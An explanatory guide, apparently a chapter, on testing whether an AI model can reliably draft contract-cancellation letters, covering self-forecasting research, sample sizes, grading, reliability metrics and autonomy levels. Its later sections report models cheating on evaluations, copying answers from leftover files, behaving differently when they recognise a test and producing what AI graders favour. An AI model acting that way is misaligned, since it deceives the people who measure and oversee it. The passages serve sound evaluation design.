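Experts can also underestimate AI. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of that forecast.

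The test is small, and its problems change over time. A commenter on the article points out that 33% means five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. But the Forecasting Research Institute had found the same error before, in a 2025 paper showing that both experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, had underestimated progress on three other tests.

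Forecasters don't always make this mistake. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was roughly right on test scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. None of these surveys covered a particular task such as contract review, but they suggest that judgements about what models can't do go out of date quickly. If the company rejected step four a year ago, it should test that step again.

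Caution costs money too. Suppose, as before, that a right letter saves £200 of a lawyer's time and a wrong one costs £20,000, and that 300 of the 400 contracts have a plain notice clause. If the model would get 99.5% of these right, the company gives up about £30,000 by leaving them all to the lawyer. If the model would get only 98% right, the company loses about £61,000 by giving them to the model. Someone relying on a hunch can't tell 98% from 99.5%, so they can lose the company money either by using the model or by not using it.

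### Asking the model before it starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

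In another experiment, the model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that always predicted correctly whether it would succeed would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

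The models saw the outcome of each contract they accepted, but they didn't all learn from it. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half. Its profits rose, even though it had hardly become better at telling which tasks it could solve, because its estimates were already slightly better than chance and so the contracts it declined were more often ones it would have failed.

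Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. A model told to stop when it is unlikely to succeed may therefore follow the instruction and still almost never stop.

These two experiments had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while estimating its chances. They therefore don't show whether reasoning would improve the forecasts. The next experiment allowed reasoning, and the reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

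### Confidence during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues also had ten models fix problems in real software, using up to 70 commands per task, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after each command. Only four of the models became significantly better at telling successes from failures by the end, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

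In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used newer models and 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of the model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, or after seeing the finished code. In another version, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating. The figures for the forecasts before the work and after looking for bugs are calculated from published averages.

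| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models predict success. Their discrimination, or how well their estimates separated successes from failures, was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards (guessing scores 0.5). With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance, but discrimination fell for all three models. Plausible code may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

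Claude's estimates during the work were no more useful. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was about as large on tasks it solved as on tasks it failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned many tasks it was going to solve.

Asking several models doesn't make a forecast reliable. Before the work, all three models made the same forecast about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared forecasts were right. So if the company asks a model to review a letter, "Find what is wrong with this deadline" is a better request than "Is this letter correct?"

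Results were more encouraging on research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence in the final answer had an average discrimination of 0.85, but halfway through the search, no signal they tried scored above 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about the line they had dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, but not interrupting a search because confidence is low.

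The difference from programming may come from how easily a model can check its work. An agent that has found a headmaster who later became an ambassador can compare him with every clue in the question, but code can look right and still fail a test the model never sees. A cancellation letter can read well even if it gives the wrong deadline, so step four may be more like the programming tasks, though nobody has tested this.

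There is also some evidence that a model's confidence is less informative on tasks it does badly, where users most need to know which answers to trust. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had models predict facts about individuals from tables of data. A model's probabilities were a better guide to which predictions were right when the model was good at the task overall.

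### Calibrated, but unable to pick out the failures

A company with past results can easily correct an overconfident forecaster. For example, it can learn that a forecast of "90%" from a particular model means about 40%. Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of correction for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the calibration gap fell from 42 percentage points to one. But the correction didn't help them tell which tasks would fail.

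In an invented example, a model writes one letter for each of ten contracts. Beforehand, a manager, a lawyer and the model itself each forecast the chance that each letter will be right. The model gets seven letters right and three wrong.

| Contracts | Result | Manager | Model | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 and 7 | Right | 70% | 99% | 40% |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 70% | 90% | 40% |
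| Calibration gap | | 0 points | 28 points | 0 points |
| Discrimination | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Suppose a manager gives each of ten letters written by a model a 70% chance of being right, and seven of them are. The manager is perfectly calibrated, but because every letter has the same rating, someone still has to read all ten to find the three bad ones.

The model is badly calibrated, because it gives three letters a 90% chance of being right and all three are wrong. Yet it ranks every bad letter below every good one, so a reviewer can find all the errors by reading the three lowest-rated letters. With enough past results, the company could convert the model's "99%" and "90%" into realistic figures. The same correction can't make the manager's forecasts separate good letters from bad, because the manager gave all ten letters 70% and they would all change to the same new number.

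The lawyer is calibrated and also separates good letters from bad ones fairly well. All five letters rated 100% are good, and so are two of the five rated 40%. A reviewer has to read only the second group. The score of 0.86 comes from comparing each of the seven good letters with each of the three bad ones, which makes 21 pairs. The lawyer rates the good letter higher in 15 pairs and the same in six. A tie counts as half, so the score is 18/21.

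Calibration is enough when the company needs only a total, such as how many hours of correction to plan for. It needs discrimination to decide which contracts to hand over or which letters to check.

### Reading success from a model's internal activity

A model's stated confidence may leave out information that its internal calculations contain. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked for this information before the model had written any of its answer. Their tool, called a linear probe, uses the long list of numbers by which a model represents each token. They built one as follows:

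1. They ran a model several times on each of a large set of mathematics or programming problems and marked the answers.
2. For each problem, they recorded the model's list of numbers at the end of the prompt.
3. They gave each number in the list a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum was high for problems the model solved and low for the others.
4. They tested the weights on new problems.

The probe was compared with two predictors that use only the question, one based on its words and the other on its length. The table shows discrimination on mathematics problems. The small Qwen model answered each problem once. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered each one five times, and the majority answer was used.

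| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

In every row, the probe predicted success better than the predictor based on the question's wording. But the probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more, perhaps because more of the outcome then depends on what happens after the prompt. A more complex probe recovered some of the lost accuracy, reaching 0.76 at high reasoning. On programming problems, the gap between the probe and the wording-based predictor was much smaller.

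The probes also showed that a problem's difficulty for people differs from its difficulty for the model. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A model that takes a long time therefore isn't necessarily struggling, nor will it necessarily get wrong the contracts that a lawyer finds hardest.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to the model with the best balance of expected success and cost. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applied probes to agents that work through several rounds of commands. These probes predicted success better than signals from the agents' output did, though only in fairly small open models.

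Ordinary users can't probe a commercial model, because products such as ChatGPT return text and keep the model's internal numbers on the developer's servers. A company that runs an open model could build a probe, but it would need marked results from many contracts. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming, so there is no reason to expect one to work on contracts. For now, probes are mainly useful as evidence that it is possible to get a better forecast from a model than its stated confidence.

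### Keeping a record of forecasts

Since managers, lawyers and models can all be wrong in either direction, the company should find out how good each one's forecasts are before it uses them. It can do so during trials it has to run anyway:

1. Before the model drafts a letter, each forecaster writes down the chance that it will be right. The model gives its forecast in a separate conversation.
2. Nobody changes a forecast after seeing the letter.
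3. A lawyer who hasn't seen the forecasts marks the letters.
4. The company compares each forecaster's average with the actual success rate, and checks whether the failures are among the letters with the lowest forecasts.
5. It relies on a forecaster only for the kind of contract and the model on which that forecaster has a good record.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower scores are better. In the example with ten contracts, the lawyer scores 0.12, the manager 0.21 and the model 0.24. The manager beats the model even though he or she cannot tell which letters will fail, so the company should also check how well each set of forecasts ranks successes above failures.

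A forecaster who always gives a model's overall success rate, p, gets a Brier score of p × (1 − p). For the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, this would be 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' own forecasts scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 at best. Anyone who knew a model's success rate from earlier trials would have forecast success better by repeating that rate for every task than by asking the model.

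Suppose the company keeps such a record for 60 contracts and the model gets nine letters wrong, a success rate of 85%.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Wrong letters among the 15 with the lowest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 95% | 2 of 9 |
| Model | 98% | 3 of 9 |
| Lawyer | 75% | 8 of 9 |

Fifteen letters picked at random would include two or three of the nine errors, so the manager's and the model's forecasts are no better than random selection for choosing which letters to check. The lawyer's forecast of the success rate is ten points too low, but the lawyer's ranking finds nearly all the errors. The company can use that ranking to decide which contracts not to give the model, and use the trial to estimate the success rate.

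The record needs to include failures as well as successes. If only two of 50 letters are wrong, a forecaster who guesses has about a one in four chance of ranking both in the half least likely to succeed. When the company changes to a new model, the lawyer has to start a new record, because the new model may fail on different contracts.

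## Testing the step with repeated trials

The company checks the forecasts by running step four on contracts for which a lawyer has already worked out the right answer.

### Setting up the trial

The company can run the trial as follows.

1. Draw contracts at random from the 400, in the state in which steps one to three leave them.
2. Add extra contracts of any kind that is rare and difficult.
3. Fix the test of success and the number of contracts before running anything.
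4. Run each contract several times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Reword the instructions in some runs.
6. Disturb the tools in some runs.
7. Record how serious each error is as well as how often errors occur.

A manager who picks the contracts by hand will probably pick tidy ones. A random sample avoids this but may miss rare cases. Suppose 16 of the 400 contracts have unsigned or conflicting amendments, and the model should respond to these by asking a manager. A random sample of 60 would contain only two or three of them on average, so the company tests all 16. The results below are invented.

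| Kind of contract | Among the 400 | Tested | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain notice clause | 300 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Amended, with nothing missing or in conflict | 84 | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Unsigned or conflicting amendments | 16 | 16 | 8 | 50% |

The model succeeded on 65 of the 76 contracts, or 86%. But difficult contracts make up a much larger share of the trial than of the real work. Weighting the success rate for each kind of contract by its share of the real work gives 96%. The separate rates are more useful than either average because the company can use them to decide which contracts not to give the model.

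The company can disturb the tools by making the contract register time out, return the supplier's address in an unfamiliar format, or return nothing. The model passes if it tries again or reports the problem, and fails if it invents an address. The company should report these runs separately because it chose how often the register would fail.

Severity needs its own column because eight overlong letters do far less damage than one wrong deadline.

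### How many contracts a claim needs

Suppose the model drafts n letters and all of them are right. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. If it fails with probability q on each contract, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The company can look for the failure rate at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

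(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 letters without an error, the bound is 4.9%, so the results are still compatible with about 20 wrong letters among the 400.

The company can also start from the success rate R it wants to show. It then needs ln(0.05)/ln(R) contracts, rounded up, all without an error. The last column gives the number of contracts needed if the company allows one failure.

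| Success rate to show | Contracts with no failures | Contracts with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 947 |

To show that the model meets the 99.5% target for step four, the company would need to test the model on 598 contracts without seeing an error, but it has only 400 contracts.

The company could make a narrower claim about this year's letters alone. The model would draft all 400, and a lawyer would check 253 chosen at random. If all 253 were right, the company could say with the same confidence that at most two of the 400 were wrong. That would spare the lawyer only 147 letters, and it wouldn't show how the model will do on next year's contracts.

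A good model can also fail such a trial. A model with a true success rate of 99.8%, well above the target, would get through 598 contracts without an error only about 30% of the time, so a failed trial doesn't show that the model falls short of the target.

The company should choose one row and column of the table before the trial and keep to them. If it extends a 598-contract trial to 947 contracts after a single failure, and passes the model if there isn't another, it gives the model a second chance. A model that succeeds exactly 99.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 598-contract trial, but about a 7.6% chance if the company extends the trial whenever it sees one failure.

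### Why extra runs don't replace extra contracts

The company could reach 600 runs by testing six contracts 100 times each. But the invented model always fails on the 10% of contracts with an amended notice period and succeeds on the rest. There is a 53% chance that six randomly chosen contracts include none with an amended notice period, in which case the company would see 600 successes in a row.

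The formula for n assumes that trials are independent, but runs on the same contract share whatever makes it easy or hard. How much this matters depends on how much failures cluster on particular tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence. Its 100 everyday tasks for AI assistants, such as answering a clinic about an appointment or checking freight charges, were built from patterns in more than ten million real requests. The model typically has to work through almost 200 files, some of them outdated.

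They ran 12 models in up to five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions). Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in total. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, and in sets of three attempts it passed at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time. The table compares these results with those expected from a model that has the same 62.5% chance on every attempt. The figures for one and two passes are calculated from the published averages.

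| Passes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Same chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

In nearly three quarters of cases, Astra's three attempts all ended the same way. It passed an attempt about 91% of the time when it passed the other two, but only about 13% of the time when it failed the other two. Its failures are therefore partly predictable on a task it has already tried. To predict failures on new tasks, someone has to read the failed attempts and find what they have in common.

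Statisticians describe how alike the runs on one item are by a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs on an item end the same way. For estimating a success rate, N contracts with k runs each are worth this many independent runs:

N × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Astra's results imply a ρ of about 0.63. If the same value applied to step four, 300 runs (60 contracts, five times each) would give about as much information as 85 independent runs. The true value for contracts could be quite different.

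Repeating trials on the same contract is still useful because it shows whether the model gets that contract wrong every time or only now and then. The repeats add little work, since the lawyer works out the answer to each contract only once.

### What the trial counts as a success

Most ShellBench tasks have a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In one task, the model has to choose a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that determined the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files.

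The success rate on this task is therefore 98% if the sources don't matter and 29% if they do. They would matter to a lawyer who has to check the letter in step four, but much less to someone looking for dinner. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's overall score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. The company therefore has to decide what counts as success before it sees any letters, because afterwards it could get almost any result it liked by finding a reason to keep or drop a criterion.

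Koc and colleagues also separated correctness from safety, which includes keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. About one in ten of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, more than twice Astra's 9.4%. On the freight task, which resembles office work, 40% of all attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

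Not all of these failures would do harm. In the tasks intended for release, the criterion that models failed most often requires a plan for picking up a child from school, and an answer fails if it doesn't mention the pickup. ShellBench records only whether an attempt met each safety criterion, so a small omission counts as much as a serious mistake.

The grader can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts, and finished third. When people graded a sample of 278 criteria without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with it about 90% of the time. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. In a separate check, the model repeatedly graded 40 unchanged pieces of work and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the variation between a model's attempts may therefore come from the grader.

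If the company uses a model to grade letters, a lawyer should check a sample of the letters it passes and a sample of those it fails. The company should also have the model grade some letters twice. If the same letter passes once and fails once, the criterion probably needs clearer wording.

### Changing the contract slightly

Running the same contract again doesn't show whether the model can handle a similar one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested this at Google with 544 simple text and image prompts, arranged in families of four. In one example, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in the foreground that aren't steaming. In another, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

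The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, which requires only one success, but between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, on the family version of pass^4, which requires no failures. The gap between the two measures was much larger for weaker models, reaching 80.1 percentage points.

These results differ from Astra's on ShellBench, where about a quarter of the sets of three attempts had no successes. In Humanity's First Exam, none of the top five models failed every version of a question in any family. Their family scores are close to the 85% to 92% expected from four independent answers, each with a 2% to 4% chance of error. On simple questions, a strong model's remaining errors seem to be scattered, and a correct answer to one version does little to guarantee a correct answer to the next.

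About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. This matters for step two, which turns scanned pages into text. If the company gives the model page images directly, it should test the model on the same contract as a scan and as typed text to see whether it misreads the page or misunderstands the clause.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because failing them would be surprising, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions. Google develops some of the models it tested. In its launch announcement, it reported that leading models had made significant progress over the previous six months, so these figures may soon be out of date.

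The company can make its own families from a few contracts. For each contract, it could keep one version unchanged, shorten the notice period from 90 days to 75 in another, move the notice clause in a third and supply the amendments in a different order in a fourth. A lawyer has to recalculate the deadline only for the version with the new notice period. As with repeated runs, the four versions count as one contract in the sample-size table.

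### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined many of these checks in one study, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They grouped its twelve metrics into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to know how a system fails as well as how often.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main finding |
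|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Result; kinds of action; order of actions; use of time and money | Results vary between runs in all models |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults; changed formats; reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats, but many are sensitive to wording |
| Predictability: does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Calibration has improved, but discrimination has improved on only one of the two tests |
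| Safety: how bad are its failures? | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of broken rules | Newer models break fewer rules, but costly mistakes still happen |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other set came from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent handles airline bookings and refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so this study used only the other 26. Nearly all agents looked more predictable on these 26 tasks than on the full set, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident.

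In one study, researchers ran each task five times. They also rewrote the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then checked whether the agent had broken any rules, such as by changing a booking without permission.

To measure how consistent the results are, they take each task's success rate over its runs, p, and average this over all tasks:

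(2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, the score means little without the success rate. The invented model that always fails on amended contracts would score 1, while the one with a one-in-ten chance of failing on any contract would average about 0.71.

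Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more routes to a solution. A company that wants the same result every time can't assume that the largest model will provide it.

They measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the normal success rate and capping the result at 1. If a model gets 90% of letters right with the original instructions and 72% with reworded ones, it scores 0.8. If rewording spoils ten letters and fixes ten others, the changes cancel out and the score is still 1, so the company should compare the results contract by contract. Models differed more in their sensitivity to wording than in their handling of tool faults,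 which is a reason to devote more of the trial to rewording.

The safety score is:

1 − share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. A model that commits a minor violation in 10% of letters scores 0.975, the same as a model that commits a serious violation in 2.5% of letters. The company would much prefer the minor violations, so it should look at frequency and severity separately, or replace the severity values with its own costs in pounds.

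Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide rare but disastrous failures. In the airline tasks, every model's most common violation was making wrong charges and refunds. Those mistakes involve exact figures, as does the deadline in step four.

Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks over the two years but hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings* adds that the same agent can score very differently on the two sets, so a company can't apply a reliability score for customer service to contracts.

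Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, one harness for each, and a language model as the judge of safety. They also switched off random word choice where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so by the formula above, an agent that succeeded on all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 10.9%, however many times it repeated them. The study is enough to show that current agents are inconsistent, but not to certify one for work that needs a 99.5% success rate.

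### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Accuracy below 100% doesn't show whether a model's failures are predictable, or whether it will fail when someone rephrases the question, so reliability has to be measured separately. A model that was always right wouldn't need these measurements, because it would also be perfectly consistent and full confidence in its answers would be justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks.

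For a nearly perfect model, the objection is stronger than this answer suggests. An agent that fails at random on 0.5% of contracts has a consistency score of about 0.98, which leaves little room for improvement. But Humanity's First Exam shows that models with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can still fall to 80.5% when they have to answer every question in a family correctly. And even if only two letters in 400 are wrong, the company needs to know whether the error is in the tone or the deadline.

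Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who wants product name ideas would rather get different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest choosing metrics that suit the work. In step four, the notice period should be the same in every run, but the sentences around it can vary.

### When a trial makes the model look too weak

A poor result may reflect how the company used the model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and examples to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails with a vague prompt and no access to the contract register might succeed with a clear prompt and the right tool. A single success shows that the model has the capability, but the model may also have it and fail because of the set-up.

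Koc and colleagues show that a model's pass rate can change substantially with its reasoning effort and harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% in the Pi harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. More effort doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 60.4% to 56.3% when its effort was raised.

Some low scores had little to do with a model's understanding of the task. Gemini 4 Carbon left no files in more than 13% of its runs in Pi and in Claude Code, but in at most 1.3% of its runs in each of the other three harnesses. A company that looked only at the pass rate might decide that the model couldn't do the work, when the runs had failed because there were no files to grade.

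Before it rejects a model for step four, the company can therefore take these steps:

1. Read the failed letters and check that the model received the whole file and returned a finished letter.
2. Rewrite any instruction that the model seems to have misunderstood.
3. Add two or three worked examples, including a contract with several amendments.
4. Give it the tools that a person would use, such as a date calculator.
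5. Try a higher level of reasoning effort and, if possible, a second harness.

If the model keeps missing the same kind of amendment after all this, the company has good reason to stop looking for a prompt that works, even though it can't prove that none exists.

The company should try these changes on one set of contracts and measure the success rate on another. Suppose five set-ups all have a true success rate of 80%, and the company tests each on 30 contracts. If their results vary independently, the best of the five will score about 88% on average, just by luck. That set-up would still be expected to succeed on only about 80% of the remaining contracts.

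### When a trial makes the model look too strong

A model can also pass a trial by cheating. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The same choice arises in a small trial. Suppose the model drafts 60 letters. It works out the notice period correctly in 50, gets it wrong in four, and copies the right one in the other six from last year's letters, which someone left in the files.

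| How the company scores the six copied answers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 93% |
| Leaves them out | 93% |
| As failures | 83% |

None of these is quite right, because nobody knows whether the model would have found the notice period without the old letters. The company should remove the old letters and run those six contracts again. To notice the copying, it has to read some of the letters the model got right and the record of which files the model opened, because checking only the failures would not reveal copying that produced a correct letter.

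Published tests have a related problem, known as contamination. A developer may include test questions and answers from the web in the training data, even by accident, and the model can then repeat the answers. Test designers guard against this by keeping some questions private. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a test of 2,700 very hard public questions and a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it has probably learned those questions rather than the subject.

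The company's own contracts are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but some may follow a standard form that a trade association has published with commentary. Changing a number is a simple check, as with the invented 47-day minimum. If the company changes the standard 90 days' notice to 75 and the model still counts back 90, it is relying on memory.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi also argues that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's view, but it is another reason to have a lawyer mark some of the letters.

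The company can make the trial harder to recognise by using real files with their usual names and clutter, and by leaving out words such as "test" and "evaluation". It can also mix trial contracts into ordinary work and have a lawyer mark the resulting letters without knowing which ones belong to the trial. If the model does clearly worse on ordinary work than in the trial, the company should use the success rate from ordinary work and look for what differs between the two settings.

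## Deciding how much autonomy the results justify

The company learns from a trial roughly how often the model gets step four wrong. It still has to decide how much autonomy to give the model, meaning how much the model does before a person reviews the work, and how much of that work someone can still undo. The company could have the model draft letters for a lawyer to read, or let it go on to step nine and send them.

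### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role the person plays. Such scales predate language models, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. The table applies the five roles to the contract review.

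| Level | Person's role | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The lawyer does the review and asks the model to find a clause or shorten a sentence |
| 2 | Collaborator | The lawyer and the model divide the work, and the lawyer can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The model plans and drafts, and asks the lawyer for advice and preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The model does everything and asks only when it is stuck or about to send a letter |
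| 5 | Observer | The model sends the letters, and the lawyer can read a log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A strong model can work at level 1, and a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. A good trial result therefore permits more autonomy but doesn't require it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, warns that people may rely too heavily on an agent even at the first level, so a low level isn't automatically safe.

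The levels don't show whether anyone can undo a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A letter that has reached the supplier is final even if three people approved it, while an unapproved draft in a folder is harmless. The company can sometimes change the action to leave time to undo a mistake, for example by having its mail software hold each letter for a day before sending it.

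More autonomy also removes the check that made the model's error rate tolerable. Suppose the model gets 5% of letters wrong and a lawyer catches 80% of those. Of 400 letters, 20 are wrong and four of those reach a supplier. The model and the lawyer together are 99% reliable, but a manager who sees only the four errors may credit the model alone and decide it no longer needs the lawyer. Without the lawyer, all 20 wrong letters would go out.

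### When review is worth its cost

The company can work out whether to keep the lawyer's review. All the costs here are illustrative. Suppose that one wrong letter in ten misses the deadline and costs £20,000, and that the other nine cost almost nothing to put right. An error then costs £2,000 on average. A review costs £15 per letter and catches 80% of errors of every kind. If the model fails on a share p of contracts, the expected cost per contract is:

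- without review: 2,000 × p
- with review: 15 + 0.2 × 2,000 × p

The two are equal when p is 15/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.94%. Above that failure rate, review pays for itself.

Suppose the model has drafted 60 letters in a trial and all of them were right. The observed failure rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 4.9%, and the decision depends on which number the company uses.

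| Failure rate | Where it comes from | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Observed in the trial | £0 | £15 |
| 0.5% | Target for step four | £10 | £17 |
| 1.6% | Middle estimate | £32 | £21 |
| 4.9% | Upper bound | £97 | £34 |

Optimism, in this decision, means acting on the first row.

The true rate is probably lower than the upper bound. The middle estimate comes from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before the trial. Under this rule, after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next letter is wrong is 1/(n + 2), here 1/62. Review is still cheaper at that rate.

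The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the model is perfect, reviewing all 400 letters wastes £6,000. If it fails 4.9% of the time, skipping the review costs the company about £25,000 more than doing it.

The company would need 319 letters in a row without an error to bring the upper bound below 0.94%. The estimate from Laplace's rule would fall below that level after 105. A company that can't run so many trials can reduce the cost of errors instead. If having software calculate the deadlines lowers the average cost of an error to £500, review saves money only when the failure rate is above 3.75%.

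### How optimism enters the decision

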